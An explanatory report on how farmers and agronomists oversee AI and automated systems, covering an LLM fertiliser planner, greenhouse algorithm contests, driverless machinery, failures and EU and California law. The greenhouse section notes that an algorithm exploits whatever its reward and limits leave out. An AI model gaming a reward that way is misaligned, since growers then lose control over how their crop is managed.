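The agronomist caught the language model's error, and the team reversed it the same day. The ceiling probably would not have caught it. Feed wheat earns nothing for extra protein, so a plan for it can leave out late nitrogen and stay under the ceiling, but that plan may still cost a milling-wheat grower the premium. As with the extension officers' reviews in Ghana, we can't tell from one caught error how many the reviewer missed.

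### Less nitrogen and similar yields

In the 2025–26 season, the researchers compared the adjusted plan with standard practice at C1 and C2.

| | C1, adjusted plan | C1, standard practice | C2, adjusted plan | C2, standard practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | 220 | 290 | 210 | 240 |
| Yield (t/ha) | 6.28 | 6.14 | 6.72 | 6.90 |
| Grain protein | 12.90% | 13.33% | 14.16% | 13.90% |

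The adjusted plan used 24.1% less nitrogen at C1 and 12.5% less at C2, with no significant difference in yield or protein at either site. But each treatment had only four plots, so the trials could have missed a large difference. The published P-values imply a margin of error of about 1.3 tonnes a hectare for the yield difference at C1 and about 0.9 tonnes at C2. At £200 a tonne, 1.3 tonnes of wheat is worth £260, far more than the nitrogen saved.

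C1 was also an easy place to save nitrogen. The researchers tested a range of fixed rates there and found no reliable difference between the best yield and the yield at any rate from 50 to 300 kilograms. Almost any plan with less nitrogen than standard practice would have passed.

The protein result at C1 matters even though it was not statistically significant. Protein averaged 12.90% under the adjusted plan, just below the 13% milling standard, while the average under standard practice was above it. With nitrogen at £1 a kilogram, the plan saved £70 a hectare, but a miller's price cut of about £11 a tonne for wheat below the standard would cancel that saving.

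The researchers also report two earlier versions that did worse. In 2023–24, the model recommended 212 kilograms of nitrogen at three sites, 18% more than the standard 180, and the extra nitrogen did not increase yield. At C1 the yield was significantly lower, and nobody recorded why.

In 2024–25, growers had no say after sowing, and the researchers applied the model's plan unchanged at C1, at C2 and in three trials at Harper Adams University. Yields did not differ significantly from standard practice, but protein was lower in all five trials, significantly so in four. In one of the university trials, protein was 12.12% under standard practice and 10.15% under the model's plan. Only C1 met the milling standard under either treatment, so the lower protein may not have lost a premium elsewhere. Still, one would expect lower protein from a rule based only on yield.

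### Did the growers' changes help?

Protein held up better in 2025–26, when growers could change the plan. Their changes may explain part of the improvement, since the adjusted plans kept a late dose of 40 to 45 kilograms at both sites. But how much they helped is unclear, because no plots that season followed the original plan without the growers' changes. The trials had also moved to different fields, with a different standard practice for comparison.

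The planner also cut nitrogen less in 2025–26 than the year before. At C1, the cut was 24.1%, down from 38.4%. The growers' changes can't explain the smaller cut, because the ceiling stopped them from raising total nitrogen. For every 100 kilograms of nitrogen saved at C1, protein fell by 0.67 percentage points in 2024–25 and 0.61 in 2025–26. Because these rates are similar, the smaller cut probably explains most of the improvement there.

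A better trial would divide each field between standard practice, the original plan and the adjusted plan. It would need a rule for when the original plan can't be followed, such as spreading each delayed dose on the next dry day. Otherwise growers would get credit for changes that could have been made by following a simple rule. A fourth set of plots, where only the agronomist changes the plan, would show what the grower adds.

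### How much authority did growers have?

The paper describes the grower as "the authoritative decision maker" and the agronomist as a safety layer. This is true of timing, because the grower's constraints determined which doses were possible, but much less true of the total amount, because growers could lower it but not raise it.

The ceiling matters because the right total varies so much. In a study of six English wheat fields from 2010 to 2012, RB209 recommended between 190 and 210 kilograms, while the most profitable rates ranged from 10 to 322. Suppose the planner recommends 200 kilograms for a field that needs 260. An experienced grower may suspect that the field needs more, but can't raise the planner's total. In the earlier formula, the ceiling reduces *s*, the share of wrong advice that the grower can correct, to zero whenever the recommended total is too low.

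There are good reasons for some limit. Language models make arithmetic mistakes, and a ceiling stops a mistake from becoming an overdose. England also has a legal target to cut the nitrogen, phosphorus and sediment that farming puts into water by at least 40% from 2018 levels by 2038. But the planner could keep the ceiling for automatic proposals and still let a grower ask the agronomist to raise it, with the reason on record. The agronomist could refuse a request that broke the law or made no sense for the crop.

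Growers could also ignore the planner and spread something else. The researchers recommend that future evaluations record both the planned doses and the doses growers apply, which would show how often growers overrode the planner without entering the change in it.

A farm management company ran both C1 and C2, so the "grower" there may not have been a farmer with a whole crop at stake. One of the paper's authors coordinated the growers' participation and works in the trials department of Velcourt, a farm management company. The planner runs on a platform on the website of Mutus Tech, the company behind Pezego. Po Yang, who has advised Mutus Tech, is again the corresponding author. A team without these ties should run the next trial.

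### Other ways to leave room for judgement

A grower can also use judgement before a plan exists, by interpreting a forecast, a sensor reading or an explanation. Researchers have tested several tools that support this, but mostly to see whether people like or use them. None of the studies in this table tested whether people made better decisions.

| Tool | Who took part | What the researchers measured or described | What a test of decisions could measure |
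| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redesigned weather maps | A start-up and its farming customers | Reactions and changes in practice | Whether farmers choose better days to spray or harvest |
| Sensor readings in a chat | Five people at two sites | Use, opinions and a few decisions | Whether users water or fertilise better than similar people without the tool |
| Explanations of cow-disease warnings | 14 farmers and 13 software providers | Ratings of clarity and trust | Whether farmers can recognise a false warning |
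| Explanations of rice-yield predictions | 12 crop scientists and 14 language models | Ratings of written advice | Whether farmers who use the advice grow rice more profitably |

### Weather forecasts without instructions

The AI monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers give probabilities instead of instructions. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* proves that farmers who understand an accurate probability do at least as well with it as with a yes-or-no message based on it.

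For example, suppose planting early, after the first rain, gains a farmer 10 units if the rain continues, but there is a 30% chance of a long dry spell instead. A farmer with irrigation would lose 20 units in a dry spell, so planting early is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit on average. A farmer without irrigation would lose 60 units, so planting early is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 60 = −11 units on average. Both farmers could decide to plant if they received only a message that the rains had probably started.

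Indian farmers also influenced what that system forecasts. In focus groups, they generally did not count rain in April or May as monsoon rain, even when it met the researchers' definition. The team therefore changed the definition to exclude rain that falls before the monsoon reaches Kerala, in the far south. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone receives advice, but it can make every later forecast more useful.

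The same paper argues that researchers should judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, not by one season's yield, because a cautious farmer might sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. This test works only if farmers understand the forecast. In *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) imagine farmers who hear that there is a 90% chance of rain in the next week and think it means heavy rain. They then change their decisions for the worse, paying for flood protection they don't need. Aitken and colleagues recommend testing the exact messages on users before sending them out.

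*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at a weather start-up that sold local forecasts based on stations in farmers' own fields. Its probability maps were more accurate than the sharp radar images farmers were used to, but the company found that farmers could take the unfamiliar look as a sign of lower quality. It held workshops with farmers, put a local farmer on its advisory board, and redesigned the maps to look more familiar while staying faithful to the model.

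The evidence for the farmers' reaction is thin. It includes a remark that a user "might say", "this looks different, it's probably worse". Three authors also list Cordulus, an Aarhus company that is presumably the start-up, as their affiliation.

The redesign may still have been sensible, since a map that farmers ignore can't help them. But a sharper-looking map could make them too sure that a field will stay dry. Researchers could test this by showing farmers both versions of the map for past days, asking which fields they would have harvested, and comparing their choices with the rain that fell.

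Some customers now send a rented combine harvester to whichever field has the best local conditions, instead of planning its route in advance from public forecasts. They also choose where to put the weather stations, which affects where the forecast is most detailed. But the company owns the stations and the data, so a farmer who leaves may lose the record needed to check its forecasts.

### Kissan-Dost: soil sensors in a chat

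Kissan-Dost ("farmer's friend" in Urdu) turns readings from soil sensors into WhatsApp messages or voice notes. A cotton farmer might get a message that soil moisture has fallen to 30%, no rain is due for five days, and the field needs water by tomorrow evening. Because the message includes the reading and the forecast, the farmer can check them by digging into the soil or looking at the sky before deciding.

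*Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat service with two managers and three field workers at a sugarcane field and a university vegetable plot in Pakistan. At each site, the researchers observed normal practice, then offered a dashboard of graphs, then replaced the dashboard with the chat service. Each stage lasted 15 days. One worker never opened the dashboard, and the others soon stopped using it. Participants used the chat service almost every day.

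This is fairly good evidence that these five people found the chat easier to use, but the comparison favoured the chat because everyone got the dashboard first and the chat service sent alerts that gave people a reason to reply. Its effect on decisions is much less clear. Ali and colleagues claim improved irrigation decisions, but their example is one manager who postponed watering after the service reported enough moisture. The sensor data supported the delay, but nobody measured whether it helped the crop or lowered the manager's costs.

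Another exchange shows why users' approval is a poor test of advice. The sensors showed very acidic soil under the spinach, and the service suggested "lime or neem oil" to correct it. Lime reduces acidity, but neem oil is a plant-based pesticide and doesn't. The worker couldn't afford the treatment, but praised the advice as "solid and correct". If neem oil had been cheaper than lime, the worker might have bought it and left the soil as acidic as before.

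The accuracy tests would not necessarily catch such errors. Four language models rated more than 90% of the service's answers to 99 invented questions as correct, but no agronomist checked the answers. On the hardest questions, the answers scored only about 75% for how closely they followed the retrieved documents.

One user, a manager, said the service needed information about the crop's growth stage, because advice that suits a young plant may be wrong for a mature one. The English planner lets a grower add this kind of information, and a chat service could easily prompt users for it.

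### Explanations that farmers like

Farmers can check a warning more easily if they know what caused it. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (Girmay and Möhrle, 2025) compared four ways a system could explain a warning of mastitis, an udder infection in dairy cows: a written sentence, a list of rules with healthy ranges, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a graph of the cow's recent measurements. Fourteen farmers rated how clear each format was and how far they would trust a system that used it. Thirteen software providers guessed what farmers would think.

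The farmers rated the rules as very clear, but many preferred the graph for deciding on treatment. The providers expected the graph to be the hardest to understand, and only three of them chose it as the best format for farmers. Some thought farmers wanted as little text and detail as possible, but one farmer complained that the written sentence wasn't detailed enough. The study had too few participants to show what most farmers want, but it does show that developers shouldn't rely on guesses about farmers' preferences.

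The graph may also be best for catching errors. As one provider pointed out, some cows always have slightly high readings. A fixed rule could flag such a cow every week, while a graph would show the farmer that nothing had changed. The study didn't test this, but researchers could by showing farmers a mix of true and false warnings in each format.

Farmers also differ in how much explanation they want. In *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025) asked 40 German dairy farmers to choose between short and detailed explanations for advice on feeding, breeding and health, then sorted the farmers into five types. One type, with seven farmers, wanted little detail. Another, with ten, wanted explanations mainly where they lacked experience, such as breeding, and none where they felt confident, such as feeding.

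That preference is understandable, but it could weaken farmers' checks on the advice. A farmer who knows feeding well is most likely to spot a bad reason for changing the ration, but can't if the system hides the reason. For an inexperienced farmer, a detailed explanation may mainly make the advice more convincing, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A reasonable compromise is to keep explanations short but always show the two or three measurements behind a recommendation.

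More explanation can also make advice worse. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, trained a model to predict rice yields in 28 fields on one Japanese farm. A language model used an analysis of what drove the predictions to write advice for farmers. It then revised the advice ten times, running further analyses before each revision. Twelve crop scientists scored every version from 1 to 7 without knowing the order. The average score rose from 3.68 for the original to 4.91 for the third revision, then fell to 2.64 for the last.

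The third revision scored well partly because it replaced vague suggestions with numbers, such as keeping water 3 to 5 centimetres deep in cool weather. But it also included an instruction to monitor daily maximum temperatures and "ensure they consistently exceed 25°C" for 40 days after transplanting. A farmer can choose a planting date that makes this more likely but can't control the weather. The numbers are also unreliable as instructions, because the data covered only 66 harvests and patterns in the data don't prove that changing the water depth would change the yield.

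Later versions added more and more financial advice, and the scientists gave them higher marks for considering costs, although the data contained no prices or costs. High marks from experts therefore don't guarantee that evidence supports the advice. Yamaguchi and colleagues also asked 14 language models to score the versions. The model that had written the advice was the worst at identifying the versions the scientists liked best, so developers shouldn't rely on a model to decide when its own explanation is good enough.

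## Systems that act on their own, and reports of failure

Growers who used the English nitrogen planner could object before anybody spread the fertiliser, but an algorithm that runs a greenhouse or a tractor by itself has usually acted before a person checks its decision. That person's influence depends on the goals and limits they set beforehand, and on whether they can notice a problem and take over in time.

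### Algorithms against growers in Dutch greenhouses

Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has run the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge since 2018. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first contest, in which five teams grew cucumbers for four months. Each team controlled a 96-square-metre compartment remotely, using algorithms to choose settings such as temperature and lighting. Experienced growers ran another compartment for comparison. The teams competed on net profit, the value of the crop minus the cost of growing it.

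| Edition | Crop | Who the algorithms competed against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Cucumber | Each other and experienced growers | One of the five teams beat the growers |
| 2019–20 | Cherry tomato | Each other and experienced growers | All five teams beat the growers |
| 2022 | Lettuce | Each other and a compartment run by the organisers | Team Koala won |
| 2024 | Dwarf tomato | Each other | Team IDEAS won |

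*Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* reports that the winning cucumber team produced 6% more saleable fruit than the growers and made 17% more profit. In the next edition of the challenge, every AI team beat the growers, a result WUR reported in *Artificial intelligence beats grower in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 2019/2020*.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because each team had only one compartment. If the five algorithms and the growers were equally good and only luck separated them, at least one algorithm would still beat the growers five times out of six. All five would beat them one time in six, so even that result could easily be luck. Still, the two results together, and the size of the cucumber team's lead, suggest that a good algorithm can at least match experienced growers at this task.

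The headline also omits that the 2019–20 winners included staff from a greenhouse builder and a greenhouse-automation company, so the growers were competing against other people who knew a lot about greenhouses.

Urban Ag News reported that the lettuce edition of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge aimed to remove human interference. WUR's *Familiar face leads team Koala to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* calls the algorithms used fully autonomous. According to *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, the algorithms set the heating, carbon dioxide, humidity, lighting, screens and vents. They also decided when to space the plants out, in steps, from 92 heads per square metre to as few as 15. But teams still made strategic choices, such as whether to install screens or lamps.

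### Deciding the goal before the crop goes in

A real lettuce crop takes weeks to grow, so an algorithm can't learn by trial and error in the greenhouse alone. Teams could first train theirs on WUR's computer models of greenhouse climate and lettuce growth. Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*, describe how their team came second of 46 in the contest's simulated round. They express the problem as maximising a total reward within limits, which in simplified form is

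maximise E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*R*ₜ], subject to E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*C*ₜ] ≤ *ω* and *c*ₜ ≤ *ε* at every time *t*

E is the expected value. *R*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, and *γ* is a number that can make later rewards count for less. *C*ₜ is a quantity the grower wants to limit over the whole season, such as fertiliser use, and *ω* is the limit. The last condition applies at every moment and could stop the greenhouse from ever getting too cold.

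A person has to define the algorithm's reward and limits, and the algorithm will exploit whatever they leave out. Liu and colleagues warn that some mistakes, such as crop damage, are irreversible, and that settings that work in a simulator may fail in a real greenhouse. A grower who waits until harvest to judge the algorithm will discover such mistakes too late to prevent them.

The 2024 contest shows how the choice of goal affects the way a crop is grown. According to WUR's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), teams earned money for ripe tomatoes per square metre, divided by the number of days to harvest. IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University in China, won mainly by planting almost twice as densely as most of its rivals. Growers normally space plants further apart so that the leaves get enough light and the plants keep a good shape.

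A grower with the right to approve each step might well have rejected that density, and would have lost the contest as a result. This is a good argument against making people approve everything. However, the contest paid for ripe tomatoes, and a grower whose customers pay for attractive plants would have been right to object. It is also unclear whether the high density came from the algorithm or the team's researchers.

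### How much people still did

In the 2024 contest, the algorithms controlled lighting, heating, carbon dioxide, water, plant density and the harvest date. The main exception was pest control. Each week, the teams had to decide which biological controls to use against threats such as whitefly, and how much of each. It is sensible to keep a person involved in this decision, because sensors can easily miss a few whiteflies, which can then multiply.

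WUR reported few penalties for manual intervention. One team's irrigation stopped, and two algorithms miscalculated the harvest date. The harvest errors only caused delays, but plants in pots can die if nobody notices that the water has stopped. One irrigation failure among a handful of crops is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows that somebody needs to be on call.

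According to Silke Hemming, who leads the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, no grower had fully automated a crop as of January 2025, although growers already used autonomous temperature control. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* describes automatic control of climate and irrigation as coming within reach of commercial growers. Automation is appealing partly because skilled growers are scarce, as WUR's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* notes, but the same shortage makes it harder to find someone who can take over from the algorithm.

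### Supervising a tractor without a driver

Outdoor farms have moved less far towards automation. Fellows wrote in *Where is agtech really headed?* (2026) that most UK farms were not yet heading towards full automation. The four large UK farms that Morrison described hope AI will become a virtual adviser on operational, financial and environmental decisions, but they still struggle to combine data from separate systems.

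Someone who supervises a driverless tractor has to notice a fault, understand it, and stop the machine or correct it. How quickly they have to act depends on the fault. At 8 kilometres an hour, a tractor travels about 11 metres in five seconds, so a supervisor looking at a screen elsewhere can't be the main protection for a person standing in front of it. The tractor has to detect people and stop by itself.

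The supervisor is more useful for slower problems. If one seed tube on a maize planter blocks and nobody notices for ten minutes, the tractor leaves about 1.3 kilometres of row unplanted, which is a tenth of a hectare when rows are 75 centimetres apart. The loss is annoying but small, so checking every few minutes may be enough. If the whole planter runs out of seed, the same delay multiplies that loss by the number of rows.

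Behzad Bashiri and Danny Mann, of the University of Manitoba, studied automation in a tractor simulator, using students with experience driving tractors. The simulated tractor pulled an air seeder, a machine that blows seed into the soil. Bashiri and Mann automated the steering and seeder control to different degrees. As automation increased, the drivers reacted faster and made fewer errors.

The simulator results suggest that automation doesn't always make people less alert. Steering straight takes attention that a driver with automatic steering can give to the seeder. But these drivers were in the cab, with one machine to watch and some work left to do. Bainbridge's argument about monitoring applies more to a supervisor who has almost nothing to do for hours. The results are therefore good evidence for automatic steering with a driver, but only weak evidence about one person supervising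 four tractors from the farmhouse.

Researchers could measure that directly in a field test by creating harmless faults, such as a false report of a blocked tube, and recording how long supervisors take to notice them in the first hour and the eighth. They should also include faults that the tractor doesn't report, because an alarm makes the supervisor's job much easier.

### A solar storm during maize planting

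In May 2024, a powerful solar storm disrupted satellite guidance on tractors in North America while many farmers were planting maize. Precise guidance normally relies on a base station at a known location. The station compares that location with the one it calculates from the satellites, then sends a correction to the tractor. This works because the upper atmosphere usually delays the signals to the station and the tractor by almost the same amount. During the storm, the delays varied too much from place to place, so the corrections became unreliable.

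Farmers could still steer by hand. Some planters have markers, arms that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. Some farmers instead stopped and waited for the signal to return, which is reasonable when an outage lasts a day or two and the weather is good, but costs more when rain is coming.

The storm could also cause trouble after the signal had recovered. A John Deere dealer warned customers that rows planted during the storm might not be where their guidance systems had recorded them. If the rows were 76 centimetres apart and the planter was 30 centimetres off, a tractor returning weeks later with perfect guidance would crush maize, because wheels aimed midway between the recorded rows would be centred only 8 centimetres from a real row.

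The driver can avoid this by looking at the crop and steering by hand, but a driverless tractor would need cameras that recognise the rows, or a person who remembers that the map is wrong. A farmer who wrote down which fields were planted during the storm would know where to be careful. So the farmer needs to know how to manage without automatic control and when it is safe to return to it.

Many autonomous machines depend on satellite guidance, although it isn't AI. The storm also affected many farms at once, which limited how much neighbours and contractors could help.

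### A milking robot without its records

In 2024, Swiss media reported a cyberattack on a dairy farmer in the canton of Zug. Attackers locked the computer that received data from his milking robot and demanded $10,000, which he refused to pay. The robot could still milk the cows, but the farmer lost access to information about them, including when they had been inseminated. When a calf died in the womb, he did not realise in time and lost the cow too.

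The attack may not have caused these deaths. Calves sometimes die before birth on farms with perfect records, and a farmer can miss the signs. But the missing dates plausibly made the problem harder to recognise, since a restless cow is more worrying if she is close to calving.

The farmer could still inspect the animals, take their temperatures and call a vet, but he could not work out an insemination date by examining a cow. A printed list of dates would have preserved the most useful information. If a farm prints one every week, it can lose at most a week of entries, and the farmer can probably remember many of those. An electronic copy is also useful, but only if attackers can't reach it through the same network.

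Things would have been much worse if the robot had stopped. If it milks 60 cows and milking one by hand takes ten minutes, milking them all by hand twice a day would take 20 hours. Even a farmer who knows how to milk by hand couldn't realistically rely on that as a backup. The farm needs a spare machine, a repair service that comes within hours, or an arrangement to use someone else's parlour.

### An AI agent and a subsidy deadline

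*How an AI agent helped a farmer beat the SFI deadline* (Case, 2026) reports that an AI agent helped Clive Bailye, an arable farmer in Staffordshire, meet the application deadline for the Sustainable Farming Incentive, which pays English farmers for environmental work. On 22 September 2026, Bailye was in a London café with one thing left to do on his application.

He had good reason to hurry. FarmingUK's *Farm groups condemn 'race for the fastest click' after SFI26 closure* (2026) reported that farmers had less than six hours to secure a share of £233 million before the window closed. The government had not fixed a closing time in advance because it depended on demand. A farmer who spent an extra hour checking an application therefore risked getting nothing.

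Mistakes can also last for years. Under the scheme's rules, *SFI26* (2026), applicants can't change a submitted application. For some kinds of work that can move between fields, the area entered for the first year is the maximum for the whole agreement, usually three years. If an agent enters 1 hectare instead of 10, the farmer can't raise it to 10 in the second year. The farmer could reject the offer and apply again, but only if applications were still open.

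Software should be good at some of the checks. For example, farmers can put no more than 25% of their agricultural land into certain actions, including land under some earlier agreements. On a 400-hectare farm with 60 hectares already committed, that leaves 40. An agent can calculate this quickly and show the result for the farmer to check.

Other answers on the form depend on what the farmer knows. Whether grassland counts as "improved" can depend on whether someone reseeded it in the past 15 years. Applicants must also expect to control the land for the whole agreement, and the farmer may doubt that if a landlord has mentioned selling a field. The agent can't find either of these things on a map, so it should ask the farmer before it fills in the form.

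The farmer answers to the government for errors. Under the rules, applicants are responsible for checking that their land is eligible, and giving false or misleading information can breach the agreement. Farmers can also be responsible for certain breaches by "agents", meaning people or firms that apply on a farmer's behalf and must register with the Rural Payments Agency, which runs the scheme. On the most natural reading, a farmer who lets AI software fill in the form through the farmer's own account is still the applicant.

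Farmers must also keep evidence of compliance for at least seven years after the agreement ends, or about ten years from the start of a three-year agreement. They would be wise to save each entry the AI agent made and the reason for it, since they may have to explain those entries long after the software has changed.

Human review is hard to do well in a race for funding, whatever software farmers use. Farmers could check a list of fields and actions before the window opens, so they only have to enter the data on the day. The government could help more by giving applicants a few days to correct mistakes without losing their place.

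### Why there are so few reports of bad advice

There seems to be no well-documented case of a farmer losing a crop or an animal because of wrong advice from an AI chat service. This is only mildly reassuring because such a loss would be hard to recognise. The Illinois nitrogen experiment and the first season of the English fertiliser trials both found that a model's advice reduced yields at some sites. Researchers could detect this by comparing plots, but a farmer who had followed the same advice across a whole field might have blamed the weather and would have had little reason to report the loss.

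Equipment failures are easier to see, so they produce more case reports. These reports can show that a failure is possible and how it unfolded. The Swiss attack shows that a robot can keep working while the farmer loses the information needed to care for the animals. But a case report can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the farms with similar robots that had no trouble. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a dead cow than about a farmer who quickly restored the data from a backup.

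A farmer's own good experience is also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a system has worked for ten seasons without a serious failure, and the risk is the same and independent each season. At the usual 95% confidence level, that risk could still be as high as 26% a season. To show that it is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 seasons without a serious failure, which they could only get by combining records from many farms.

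### What a manual fallback needs

A manual fallback keeps the farm running when an automatic system stops or can't be trusted. Since nobody knows how often these systems fail, it makes sense to plan around how quickly a failure does harm. A greenhouse may need someone who can restore irrigation within hours, while a maize grower who loses guidance can often wait until the next day.

Farms should also distinguish failures that affect only them from failures that affect everyone nearby. A neighbour's milking parlour is a good backup against a cyberattack on one farm, but not against a regional power cut. During the 2024 storm, a planter with working markers and someone who knew how to use them would have helped, whereas borrowing another satellite-guided tractor would not have helped much.

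People need to practise taking over, because a written plan may not reveal missing passwords, broken valves or skills nobody has used for years. A farmer could turn off automatic steering for one field each spring, or disconnect the herd computer for a morning and see whether the staff can find every cow due to calve that month. Discovering an incomplete list during a drill is much safer than discovering it during an attack.

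Greenhouse growers could go further by running one compartment themselves for a whole season. Suppose a business has ten equal compartments and its algorithm makes 17% more profit than its growers, as the winning cucumber team did. Running one compartment by hand would reduce total profit by about 1.5%. The growers would stay in practice, and the business could compare the results each year to see whether the algorithm was still worth using.

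## Laws, standards and contracts

A farmer can take over from an automatic system only if its maker has provided a way to do so and the contract allows it. Some laws now require that for certain machines. The best-known rule on human oversight, in the EU's AI Act, doesn't bind anyone yet and will probably never cover ordinary crop advice.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act puts most of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

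- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

This is a good list of what a human check needs, but it wouldn't necessarily give the farmer control. The business that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, chooses who oversees it. If an advice company runs the software and sends farmers the results, the overseer may be the company's agronomist. The oversight is also meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not the farmer's profit.

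People who can override an error may still fail to notice it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance, and that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. An extension officer who knows about automation bias may still have no time to check 200 drafts before approving them.

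### Is crop advice high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas of use that qualify, including employment, access to essential services, and critical infrastructure. Farming advice isn't one of them, so software that tells a farmer whether to spray fruit is not high-risk on this basis. Software that assigns shifts to fruit pickers according to their past performance could be, because it is used in employment.

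Irrigation is less clear, because critical infrastructure includes the water supply. The European Commission says the category covers safety components whose failure could endanger people's lives and health and disrupt society. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway". A controller that waters one farm's tomatoes is very unlikely to qualify, but one that prevents dangerous failures in a regional water network might.

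A system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that making a product perform better is not a safety function. A component can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, but "purely financial loss" isn't enough. In the Commission's example, AI that only schedules a boiler's heating is not a safety component, but AI that controls how the boiler burns gas may be, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide.

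By the same reasoning, the camera software that stops a robot from hitting a child is a safety component, while the software that tells wheat from weeds normally isn't. A lost wheat crop might count as damaged property, but a disease app on a phone would still fall outside this route because it isn't part of a regulated product.

According to a briefing on Mondaq, under the draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. So a vendor can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having an agronomist approve the output, nor does an unregulated app become regulated because nobody checks its output.

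The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also postponed the duties in July 2026. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to five systems a farm might use.

| System | Does Article 14 apply? | From when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App that recommends fungicide or fertiliser | No | Not applicable |
| Software that assigns work to pickers by past performance | Probably | 2 December 2027 |
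| AI safety component in a public water supply | Probably | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that detects people around a driverless weeding robot | Not directly, but machinery law must include similar requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| The same AI in a tractor covered by EU tractor law | Not directly | Depends on future tractor rules |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply to most systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) that was updated in October 2026.

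Some lighter duties already apply to farm advice. The law firm Cooley notes that the rules on telling people they are dealing with a chatbot took effect on 2 August 2026. Businesses that use AI must also take steps to help their staff understand it, but the European Union has made clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding. A farmer can therefore expect to be told that a chatbot wrote the advice, but has no right under the Act to have anyone check it.

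### Supervising a machine without a driver

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's new machinery law, covers the design of new machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. It defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising an autonomous mobile machine. The supervisor could be the farmer, a contractor or somebody in the manufacturer's control room.

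Where a machine needs remote supervision, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and be alerted to dangers. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen, while doing so. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. A farm with poor mobile coverage could therefore lose working hours whenever the connection drops.

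The machine must also keep people safe without the supervisor's help. It must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. Manufacturers must avoid designs that require long periods of concentrated monitoring, which fits Bainbridge's warning that people can't stay attentive for long to a display that rarely changes.

These rules require a way to stop the machine, but they give the supervisor very little control over how it farms. Somebody who thinks a robot is planting too deep can stop it but can't use the supervisory controls to change the depth. Sprayers are a partial exception, because their operators must be able to adjust the application rate easily and stop spraying immediately from the operating position.

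Manufacturers must also make it possible to record the safety decisions of self-learning machines and keep the data for a year. But the regulation allows these records to be used only to show authorities that the machine complies, so a farmer can't demand them under this rule to find out why a robot hit a gate.

The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors that fall under the EU's separate tractor law, but it covers machinery mounted on them. The tractor law was already in the part of the AI Act's annex where Article 14 doesn't apply directly, according to a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The July amendments moved other machinery there too. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now be written into the machinery law. The Commission must still write these requirements.

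*Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025), a position paper from the German workplace-safety body KAN, states that current assistance systems don't detect people reliably enough to meet the legal standard. KAN wants tests with dummies of adults and children in everyday clothes, including some kneeling or lying down. The paper contains no test results, but KAN represents employers, workers, governments and accident insurers, so its doubts aren't just the view of one interest group.

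### California: a person at the controls

As of 2025, section 3441 of California's workplace-safety rules required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment whenever it moved under its own power. An exception let the operator of a furrow-guided machine walk beside it, within 10 feet of the controls, at no more than 2 miles an hour. In 2022 the state's safety standards board rejected a request from the tractor maker Monarch to change the rule.

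KAN's doubts about sensors support California's caution. But the same paper reports that climbing on and off machines causes at least half of the accidents with manually operated farm machinery, and predicts that driverless machines will expose workers to less dust, heat and pesticide. Keeping a person on board may protect bystanders while operators continue to be injured, and a bored operator could still miss a person in the crop.

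California's rules on pesticide advice focus on what the adviser knows. Under the state's Food and Agricultural Code, anyone who advises on agricultural pest control generally needs a pest control adviser's licence. The adviser must put each recommendation in writing, sign it and give the grower a copy. The document names the pest, the pesticide and the dose, and the adviser must certify that they have considered less environmentally harmful alternatives.

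Neither rule guarantees that the farmer has control. The operator may be a hired worker who has to follow the plan, and a licensed adviser may work for a company that sells pesticides. But the adviser's signature does give the grower a named person who has to answer for the advice.

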